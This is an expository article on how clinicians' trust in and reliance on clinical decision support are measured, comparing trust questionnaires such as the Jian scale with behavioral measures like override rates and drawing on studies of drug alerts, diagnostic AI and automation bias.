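# Stated and Behavioral Measures of Reliance on Clinical Decision Support

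## Trust, reliance and clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. One familiar kind warns a doctor who orders a drug to which the patient is allergic. A much newer kind uses a language model to suggest diagnoses during the consultation. The clinician makes the final decision in either case, so the effect on patients depends both on how good the advice is and on what the clinician does with it.

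Hospitals and researchers use stated and behavioral measures to study how clinicians use advice from decision support software. Stated measures are what clinicians report in questionnaires and interviews about their trust, their confidence or the usefulness of the software. Behavioral measures record what clinicians do, for instance whether a doctor followed a recommendation, opened the supporting information or spent two seconds on a warning. One kind of measure is not a reliable substitute for the other, and neither is reliable evidence that the software is working safely. Most of the terms needed to explain why come from older research on aircraft, ships and factories.

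### Four kinds of advice

The drug alert is the simplest form of clinical decision support. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied one such system in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital, where 374,133 medication orders set off 39,286 alerts in eleven months. Fixed rules checked each order for problems of dose, age, allergy, kidney function or interaction with another drug. After an alert, the doctor can change the order or leave it as it is. Some alerts, called interruptive, hold up the order until the doctor clicks a button or gives a reason. The Seoul alerts were passive lines of text that needed no answer, so a doctor who read one and disagreed left the same record as a doctor who never noticed it.

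A risk score is a probability or a category, such as the chance that a lung cancer will return. A doctor can take a 12% risk seriously and still change nothing, and has nothing to accept or reject until someone adds a recommendation to the score. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert at NYU Langone Health in New York that adds one. An algorithm sorts diabetic patients aged 75 and over into three bands of life expectancy, using their age, other illnesses and past use of care. The alert then suggests a change of medication and a blood-sugar target to suit the band.

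A clinician who uses an image classifier can make the same kind of judgment without it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A doctor in this position naturally compares the two answers and, where they differ, has to decide which is mistaken.

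Language-model assistants respond in prose and often give reasons for their suggestions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) points out that these reasons can help a physician check a suggested diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the assistant made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. A physician might ask one suggested question, ignore the rest, and settle on a diagnosis the assistant had ranked third, and no button click would record any of this. The advice may already have helped shape the physician's decision by the time the two can be compared.

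### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behavior

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A doctor using a classifier faces uncertainty because she cannot inspect everything behind its answer, and vulnerability because she and her patient bear the consequences if it is wrong.

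Other authors had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention, or as the state of having put oneself at risk, which is closer to behavior. Lee and See separated these using an older scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. For example, a doctor believes that the dosing software handles kidney disease well, so she trusts it and intends to follow it. She then either changes the dose as it advises or does not. Reliance is the last step, the behavior of letting the advice shape the decision.

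Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Many other factors can affect whether a person who trusts automation relies on it. They mention workload, the operator's confidence in their own ability, lack of time, and cases where using the automation takes more effort than it saves. Trust and reliance also need separate definitions because, if trust simply meant following the advice, clinicians who trust it would follow it more often by definition, and there would be nothing to test.

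Their review adds a second question, whether the trust fits the system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Specificity is how closely the trust attaches to particular functions: a doctor may have good grounds to trust a system's allergy warnings and poor grounds to trust its dose warnings, in which case a single rating of "the system" blurs the two. (How well questionnaires cope with this is a matter for the next section.)

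### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give an example of each from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

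False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 in every 1,000 drug orders contain a serious error, and that an alert catches nine of the ten but also fires on a tenth of the sound orders. That gives 9 real warnings and 99 false ones, so about 8% of alerts deserve attention. A doctor who learns to dismiss the alerts is responding reasonably, but will also dismiss the nine real warnings.

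Automation bias is one route to misuse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias appears as either an omission error, in which the user misses a problem because the software gave no warning, or a commission error, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation.

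Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine hypothetical patients on a simulated system. Each list of drugs included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. With no software checking their work, the students missed the unsafe drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%. In a third condition, the software failed to flag the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students then missed the real error in 77.8% of scenarios, considerably more than with no software, and dropped the safe drug in 64.3%. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

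The participants were students in a simulator, and practicing doctors might do better. The 77.8% figure may also overstate the effect of a missing alert alone, since the false alarm could have convinced some students that they had already found the problem. Still, neither limitation easily explains the difference from unaided work.

The two errors match two habits, compliance and reliance, that Meyer distinguished in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while no alert sounds. Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly, as above, to cover both habits. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two habits leave different records. A hospital can count the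 alerts that its doctors dismissed, but it has no list of the dangerous orders that went through because no alert fired.

### Said, done, and right

Studies need to assess separately what clinicians say about a system, what they do with its advice, and whether what they did was right. The third concerns appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that agreement with an AI cannot establish appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will make good decisions on average without showing any ability to spot a bad one.

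Two reviews suggest that researchers study clinicians mainly through interviews, while most experiments that measure reliance objectively use participants who are not clinicians. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a 2025 review by Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, found 27 studies, of which 16 were purely qualitative. Raees and Papangelis searched across all fields for experiments that scored appropriate reliance objectively and found 22, of which 20 used novices.

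To say whether a decision was right, one needs a ground truth: an independent standard for judging both the advice and the decision. Lyell and colleagues had a firm one because they planted the errors themselves. In real records somebody has to work it out afterwards. Park and colleagues gave 382 alerts to a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse, who read the patients' charts and judged whether each alert was clinically relevant and whether the doctor had responded appropriately. With correct and wrong advice in the rows and the doctor's response in the columns, their counts fill a two-by-two table:

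| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice correct** | Appropriate (13) | Under-reliance (15) |
| **Advice wrong** | Over-reliance (8) | Appropriate (340) |

The panel could not judge the doctor's response in the remaining six cases, all of which involved wrong alerts. Over-reliance and under-reliance are misuse and disuse at the level of a single decision.

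Doctors overrode 92.9% of these alerts, but 92.4% of their responses were appropriate. The second figure offers little reassurance, because nearly all the alerts were wrong and a doctor who ignored every one without reading it would have scored between 91% and 93%. The top row is more informative, since it shows that doctors rejected 15 of 28 correct warnings. A later section gives formulas that treat the rows separately.

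Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so their counts do not describe the hospital's alerts in general. Before the reviewers settled their differences by discussion, their agreement was moderate on the alerts (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and only fair on the doctors' responses (0.28). In the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed, panels began with the doctor's stated reason for an override and then checked it against the chart and the guidelines, so ground truth can also depend partly on what doctors say.

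### Two cases that pull the questions apart

A doctor may distrust a sepsis risk score but start treatment whenever the score passes a threshold, because the hospital requires it. She would report low trust on a questionnaire, while her log would show that she always followed the score. Raees and Papangelis allow that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. By the behavioral definition, she relies on the score because it determines what she does. Her reliance is appropriate for patients whose score is correct and is over-reliance for those whose score is wrong. Automation bias doesn't explain this over-reliance, because she never stopped thinking critically about the score. Training her to be more skeptical would not reduce it, so the hospital would have to change its rule.

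Overrides can also reflect someone else's judgment. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, includes 18 overrides that doctors explained in their own words. In six of them, the doctor wrote that another provider had recommended the drug.

A doctor can trust the system and agree with its advice but not follow it because the patient refuses the treatment. Viswanadham and colleagues found 69 comments on the New York diabetes alert in which clinicians reported that the patient had declined or resisted a reduction in medication, even where the clinician thought it appropriate. One clinician wrote, "Patient refuses to reduce meds." Clinicians commented on only about 1% of the 66,634 alerts, so these comments show that the situation occurs but are weak evidence of how often. An alert for high blood pressure in kidney disease offered "will discuss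 with patient" as a reason for overriding. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that clinicians chose this reason in 179 of 1,243 firings, and all 179 counted as overrides.

The table cannot settle how to classify this case. The doctor rejected advice that was correct under the guideline, which counts as under-reliance, but the decision was right given what a doctor may do to a patient who refuses. Whoever sets the ground truth has to decide beforehand whether "correct" describes the recommendation in general or the decision for this patient, taking the patient's wishes into account.

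### Why the gap matters for patients

*The effect of medical explanations* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Decision support is supposed to reduce such harm, but it can fail when clinicians follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. In 45 of the 158, the drug combination raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and in 34 it raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal. The reviewers identified these risks but did not count injuries.

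Clinicians can also rely on decision support too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Over-reliance may be less common in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in working practice where a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the physicians used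 the good suggestions and discarded the bad ones.

A hospital that measured only acceptance would have judged the mammogram readers favorably when they were making mistakes. If the Seoul hospital had tried to lower its override rate on the alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed, it would have been pressing doctors to follow advice that was wrong in 354 of 382 cases.

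## What trust questionnaires measure

A doctor who says she trusts AI may be describing her attitude to technology, her opinion of AI in medicine, her experience with one system, or her view of one recommendation. Researchers report all four as trust, but the same doctor can feel differently about each. A hospital trying to predict how she will respond to a particular system's advice learns little from her attitude to technology.

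### Four attitudes under one name

A general disposition to trust technology is close to a personality trait, and people have it before they encounter a particular system. Küper and colleagues measured it in the dermatologists they studied with six statements, such as "Technology is reliable", and used a different set to measure trust in the lesion classifier. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of software that turns questions into database queries, makes a similar distinction, following a theory by Hoff and Bashir. In that theory, dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from past experience with a system.

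A clinician's general opinion of AI in medicine does not concern any particular product, and it may be a poor guide to what they think of the products they know. In *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists’ acceptance*, a favorable attitude to AI in general had no direct effect on whether endoscopists accepted existing AI applications in their field. Acceptance depended on their trust in those applications and on their beliefs about AI.

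Hospitals usually want to know how much people trust a particular system after using it. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, respondents averaged 3.92 out of 5 for trust in the system and 3.30 for their general disposition to trust automation.

Trust in a system's recommendations can vary from patient to patient. In *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals who assess autism watched a series of videos and rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 7 after each one. They answered general questions about AI only at the end. Researchers can compare case-by-case ratings with whether the AI was right in each case, which they cannot do with a single rating of the whole system.

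### Items and scoring

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced the most widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a US Air Force report that became a journal article in 2000. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from the groups. Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system," and the other seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system." Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

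The researcher scores the questionnaire by subtracting each negative item's rating from 8, then averaging all 12 items. A doctor who gives every negative item a 2 and every positive item a 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4. Mixing positive and negative items reduces the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Someone who gives every item a 6 scores 4.3 instead of 6. For the same reason, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reworded three items of another trust scale, so that "very predictable" became "very unpredictable."

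The Jian scale is popular but has some odd features. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) adapts it to a decision aid, and the last item in that version is "I am familiar with the automated decision aid". A doctor can be familiar with software that she has learned to ignore. Another item is about whether the aid "provides security", and a dermatologist judging a lesion classifier would have to decide what that means. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's scale database complain that Jian and colleagues never reported how they got from words to statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements as items. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the scale itself biases answers and found a skew toward positive ratings.

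A newer questionnaire, presented by Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) in *Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct*, has a clearer structure. It has 30 statements, five each for global trust, integrity, unbiasedness, perceived performance, vigilance and transparency. The five global trust items also serve as a short form, which Küper and colleagues gave their dermatologists. Respondents rate their agreement with items such as "I believe in the system" on a five-point scale. Wischnewski and colleagues developed the final version with 883 people who read about fictional systems for detecting skin cancer, spotting poisonous mushrooms and driving a car.

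Other researchers write their own items for clinicians. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Their trust scale has three five-point items, on whether AI provides reliable insights, whether it complements clinical expertise, and whether understanding AI outputs increases trust. The item about understanding is a strange one to include, since a nurse who trusts no AI system because she understands none of them could strongly agree with it and so raise her trust score. That item had the highest average of any statement in the survey, 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for reliable insights.

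### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid. Most trust studies report one kind of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the items on a scale agree with each other. When the items vary by similar amounts, alpha depends on just the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

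alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Darla and colleagues report an alpha of 0.743 for their three trust items, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.49. Twelve items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.92, so a long scale's high alpha may be partly due to its length. Using items that are near-synonyms also raises alpha. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a three-item version of the Jian scale, with an alpha of 0.97, in which respondents rate their confidence in an AI assistant, its reliability and how far they can trust it.

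Cronbach's alpha is calculated only from answers to the questionnaire, so it can be high even if the items don't measure trust in the software. Suppose that every doctor in a department rates the software according to how much she likes the colleague who introduced it. Their answers to the items would correlate closely and alpha would be high, but the score would measure the colleague's popularity. It might not predict well which doctors follow the software's advice.

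A low alpha limits how well a score can predict anything, because the random part of the score has no predictive value. A high alpha removes that limit but does not guarantee that the score predicts well. The five items Küper and colleagues used had an alpha of 0.9, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved toward the AI's advice.

Validity is harder to establish, because researchers have to compare the score with something else. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* did this for the full Jian scale. In its first study, 270 Americans recruited online read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Readers of the favorable description of the medical app scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than readers of the unfavorable one, so the scale responds to a system's apparent quality.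 People who generally trust machines also tended to score higher, at least when the system performed well. A general tendency to trust other people made no significant difference.

In the same study, trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in intention to use each system when combined with participants' background and the description they had read. But participants rated statements about their intentions, such as "I expect that I would follow the system's recommendation", directly after rating their confidence in the same imaginary system. Much of the agreement could come from people answering similar questions in a similar way. The researchers acknowledge that people do not always act as they intend, and suggest testing the scale against actual behavior.

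It is also unclear whether the Jian scale measures one thing or two. Researchers found that its positive and negative items form separate but related groups. Distrust may be more than the absence of trust, in which case averaging all the items hides the difference between the two. But the researchers could not rule out that the negative wording itself produced the grouping.

### Trust and sicker patients

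Darla and colleagues also asked their 57 respondents how much they would trust AI for four kinds of patient. The table shows how many said they would trust it somewhat or strongly.

| Patient | Would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 (75%) |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 (47%) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 (44%) |
| In the emergency department, problem not yet identified | 25 (44%) |

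The percentage for the stable patient differs significantly from each of the other three, which do not differ significantly from one another. The percentages are rough because there were few respondents. The 95% confidence interval for intensive care, for example, runs from 32% to 57%.

Darla and colleagues conclude that clinicians want more human judgment when a patient is sicker. That may be right, but respondents could also have assumed that AI is less accurate for unstable patients, or have thought equally well of it for all patients but worried more about the harm a mistake could do to sicker ones. The questions didn't name a system or say how accurate it was, so the answers can't be used to tell which explanation is correct. Respondents were giving their opinion of AI in medicine, and a hospital should not use their answers to predict how its staff will respond to a particular sepsis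 alert.

In interviews for the same study, five of the clinicians discussed five decisions in the care of a man in septic shock, a life-threatening response to infection. They were skeptical about using AI for routine steps, such as giving the initial fluids, and more receptive for complicated choices, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure. One would expect the reverse if sicker patients need more human judgment because their care is complicated. Five people are too few to overturn the survey, but the interviews suggest that clinicians' answers depend a good deal on whether the question describes a patient or a decision.

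### Sources of error

Many of the Emory answers were guesses about an unfamiliar situation, since 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Even the word "AI" may have affected them. When Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts, eight preferred the version that did not mention AI, and one physician said that people were getting burnt out by the term. (The paired alerts differed in several ways at once, so the label may not be the whole explanation.)

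People also tend to give answers that reflect well on them, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. This could skew clinicians' answers in either direction. A doctor might exaggerate her trust to please the employer who bought the software, or exaggerate her caution because good doctors are supposed to check. All 57 Emory respondents rated transparency as important or very important. They may well have meant it, but few clinicians would tell a researcher that they don't care where the advice comes from. Because everyone endorsed the item, it also cannot distinguish clinicians who would read an explanation from those who would skip it.

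The timing of a trust questionnaire matters because trust changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a system make errors, even though it was performing within expected bounds. Researchers usually give the 12-item Jian scale only at the end of a task because completing it interrupts the work. But late ratings may be influenced by what participants have already done. Küper and colleagues asked dermatologists about their trust in a system after it had advised them on 24 lesions, five times wrongly. A dermatologist who had mostly followed the advice might report more trust simply to be consistent.

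Questionnaire results also depend on who answers. Darla and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists, flyers, departmental talks and word of mouth, so they could not calculate a response rate or compare respondents with clinicians who did not respond. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. Of the 22 respondents who had used AI in practice, 17 were moderately confident or confident in its recommendations, but clinicians who lost confidence and stopped using it early may be missing from that group.

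A bigger sample reduces chance error but leaves most of these problems in place. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 physicians in January and February. More than 80% said they use AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and over three-quarters said it gives them an advantage in caring for patients. Most of this use is for documentation and summaries, so the figures are weak evidence of trust in diagnostic or treatment advice. The association also reports that 88% of physicians are concerned about losing skills, but that figure includes those who are only mildly concerned. In the same survey, 40% said they were equally excited and concerned about AI. A single scale from distrust to trust would probably place them in the middle, alongside colleagues who have no particular view.

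Finally, many studies ask what clinicians intend to do. Dingel, Kleine and colleagues pooled studies of intention in *Predictors of Healthcare Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In the scheme that Lee and See adopted, intention comes between trust and behavior. Preferences also don't show what clinicians will do. Ten of the 11 clinicians who saw the mock alerts at Emory preferred a version that let them opt in to the recommendation. Darla and colleagues warn that clinicians in a busy unit may miss optional alerts or put them off, so the preferred design may not be the most effective.

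### Counting studies of trust

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behavior, and only six used a calibration measure, such as how often clinicians' trust was appropriate. Some studies used more than one method. Twenty-eight of the 57 reported gains in stated trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, while 11 reported favorable changes in behavior.

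The counts suggest that gains in stated trust are reported more often than gains in behavior mainly because more researchers asked about trust. The 28 favorable results for stated trust equal 68% of the 41 studies that used self-report. The 11 favorable results for behavior equal 65% of the 17 studies that observed it, if all 11 came from those studies. This comparison is crude because the categories overlap, and Strong and colleagues say that the studies are too varied to establish the size or direction of any gap between stated trust and reliance.

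Strong and colleagues count higher acceptance rates, fewer overrides and fewer second opinions as "favorable", along with appropriate reliance. But fewer second opinions are good only if the advice was right. Ten of the 57 studies reported harmful effects, including clinicians who accepted incorrect recommendations and clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to adopt the system.

### What logs miss

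Despite these faults, questionnaires and interviews are still useful to hospitals. A log contains nothing about clinicians who never open the software, and a hospital still deciding whether to buy a system has no log. The 35 Emory respondents without experience of AI could still say what worried them and what they would want from it.

Asking people also reveals their reasons. An emergency physician at Emory told interviewers, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs." If that physician overrode an alert, the log would record a rejected recommendation, and the hospital might respond by adjusting the algorithm or retraining staff. Neither would help if the measurements were the problem. Among the 22 respondents who had used AI, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, which calls for a different remedy.

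Acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that clinicians largely leave trust and accountability to institutions. If one doctor follows a recommendation because her hospital approved the system, and another follows it after checking it against the chart, the log may record both as acceptances. The hospital would want to distinguish the two, especially if its approval process is weak.

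Some fears are about changes too slow to show up in any record of alerts. One intensive care physician at Emory said their own examination skills were worse than the previous generation's, and that the skills of the doctors coming after them had eroded further.

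## What override and dismissal rates measure

The override rate is the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians do not follow. A hospital can calculate it from its logs without surveying clinicians, and it is usually high. Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the 17 papers that van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006). Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a large Alabama hospital in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98% override rate for 850,672 medication alerts in the same year.

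The Alabama alerts come from fixed rules that compare each prescription with the patient's recorded allergies. Doctors override 98.9% of them, but that rate alone can't show whether nearly all the alerts are worthless or the doctors have stopped reading them.

### A thousand alerts

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 alerts and that 100 are warranted, meaning that a careful clinician who knew the whole case would act on them. A perfect clinician acts on those 100 and overrides the other 900. A second clinician overrides 90% of alerts at random without reading them, including about 90 of the warranted ones. A third overrides all 100 warranted alerts and 800 of the others. All three have an override rate of 90%.

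| Clinician | Warranted alerts overridden (of 100) | Unwarranted alerts overridden (of 900) | Override rate | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 900 | 90% | 100% |
| Random | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% |
| Always wrong on warranted alerts | 100 | 800 | 90% | 89% |

In general, if w is the share of alerts that are warranted, m is the share of warranted alerts that the clinician overrides, and u is the share of unwarranted alerts that she overrides, then:

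override rate = w × m + (1 − w) × u

A hospital wants m to be low and u to be high. Even if it knows w, which most hospitals don't, the override rate gives it only one equation with two unknowns.

Lowering the override rate is therefore not an improvement in itself. If the random clinician cut her rate from 90% to 50% and still read none of the alerts, she would act on 40 more warranted alerts and 360 more unwarranted ones.

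An override rate higher than the share of unwarranted alerts shows that clinicians missed some warranted ones. A clinician who overrides 989 of the 1,000 alerts acts on only 11, so she misses at least 89 of the 100 warranted ones. The Alabama prescribers accepted 1,074 alerts, about 1% of the total. If more than about 1% of the alerts were warranted, the prescribers missed some of them. Finding out how many were warranted requires reading charts.

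### Alerts fired, alerts seen and patients

The choice of denominator can greatly change an override rate. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) covers six months of hospital alerts at the Mayo Clinic, where 51.1 million alert events were logged. Of these, 92.7% were passive or never appeared on a screen, and only 3.7 million were interruptive alerts. Al Wahsh and colleagues divided overrides by the alerts presented to users, which gave override rates of about 75% to 95% for interruptive alerts. Dividing by every logged event would have given a rate of at most 7.3%, even if users had overridden every interruptive alert.

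An alert logged as "presented" may not have been seen, since a log can record that a window opened but not that anyone read it. The log may also disagree with the patient's chart. *Characterization and validation* checked 65 overridden alerts against charts and found that 88% matched. The mismatches arose because some alerts were missing from the chart.

A different problem is that repeated alerts can inflate the override rate. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied an alert in Singapore that prompted doctors to reconsider urinary catheters that had been in place for a long time. The alert returned each time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone answered it. It appeared 66,049 times for 1,874 patients, or about 35 times per patient, and doctors dismissed it 91.2% of the time. If one patient's doctors dismiss the alert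 34 times and then review the catheter on the 35th, the override rate is 97% if the hospital counts alerts and zero if it counts patients. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors review catheters needs the per-patient rate.

Repeats are common elsewhere too. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They defined a repeat as an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. For a typical clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders about recommended care and 32% of drug alerts. A doctor who decides once that a patient needs two interacting drugs may add several overrides to the log by renewing both prescriptions several times.

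Some researchers report these quantities separately. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* defines completion as the share of visits with an alert in which someone carried out the task. It also counts how many times the alert fired for each completion, which measures the burden on staff. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes a planned test of a machine-learning alert about opioid overdose. It proposes to report both the share of alerts that lead to an accepted order for naloxone, the overdose antidote, and the share of patients who get at least one such order.

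The acceptance rate for machine-learning alerts can depend on whether researchers count prescriptions or individual recommendations. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested a system called MedGuard in the outpatient clinics of a Taiwanese hospital. MedGuard's developers used 1.3 billion prescriptions to work out which drugs go with which diagnoses. The system alerts a doctor who prescribes a drug that the patient's recorded diagnoses don't explain, and suggests diagnoses that may be missing. Doctors accepted 56.6% of alerts counted by prescription but only 46.4% counted by recommendation, which gives override rates of about 43% and 54%. The rates differ because Liu and colleagues treated a prescription as accepted if the doctor took up any of the suggestions on it.

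An average override rate can also hide differences between alerts and between prescribers. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs and kidney function, 40 of 584 prescribers received almost half the alerts. The overall override rate was 78.2%, but those 40 prescribers overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the other 544 averaged 70%.

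### Closing a window and rejecting its advice

The numerator is also hard to define. In an earlier study, Park and colleagues counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged after an alert. In their 2022 study of the Seoul emergency department, they also counted cases in which the doctor withdrew the order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours. They added these cases because many doctors had done this, and under the old definition it counted as accepting the advice.

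A doctor can also close the window and follow the advice later. This seems to have happened often with the kidney-disease alert described earlier, which recommended blood pressure drugs, a blood test and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. If postponing counts as not following the advice, doctors did not follow it in 74% of alerts. Clicking "accept" only put the orders in a basket for the doctor to sign. Doctors placed the blood test in 28.2% of alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so the alert led directly to a signed blood test about 9% of the time. They signed no orders for the specialist consultation.

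In a randomized trial, doctors who received the alert took an action in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors in the control group, even though the figures above make the alert look like a failure. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in CKD* (2024), systolic blood pressure also fell more in patients whose doctors received the alert, although similar proportions of both groups achieved adequate control.

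Timing is the likely explanation. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, often before she had examined the patient or repeated the blood pressure reading. A doctor could close it, see the patient, and then prescribe the recommended drug from the ordinary ordering screen, and the log would still record an override. Detecting the alert's effect requires comparison with the control group, because some patients would have received the same treatment without any alert.

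Acceptance does not prove agreement either. The drug order in the kidney-disease alert was checked by default, and in four cases doctors appear to have signed it by mistake. One patient wrote that their medication list included losartan, which they had never taken. The doctor replied that it looked like a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the list.

At the Mayo Clinic, some overrides may not have reflected disagreement with the alert. The most overridden alert notified doctors that nobody had verified the list of medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. Verification involves both pharmacists and physicians, and the alert fired when a physician entered the process before the pharmacist had finished. A physician who closed the alert might still have agreed that someone should verify the list.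 Four of the eight most overridden alerts existed mainly to satisfy regulatory or documentation requirements, so the hospital could not simply remove them.

Two hospitals may classify the same act in opposite ways. In Singapore, Wang and colleagues counted a doctor who gave a reason for leaving the catheter in as having acknowledged the alert, not dismissed it. In the American kidney-disease trial, a doctor who gave a reason for not prescribing had overridden the alert. Comparing the 91.2% in Singapore with the 59.6% in the American trial therefore makes little sense.

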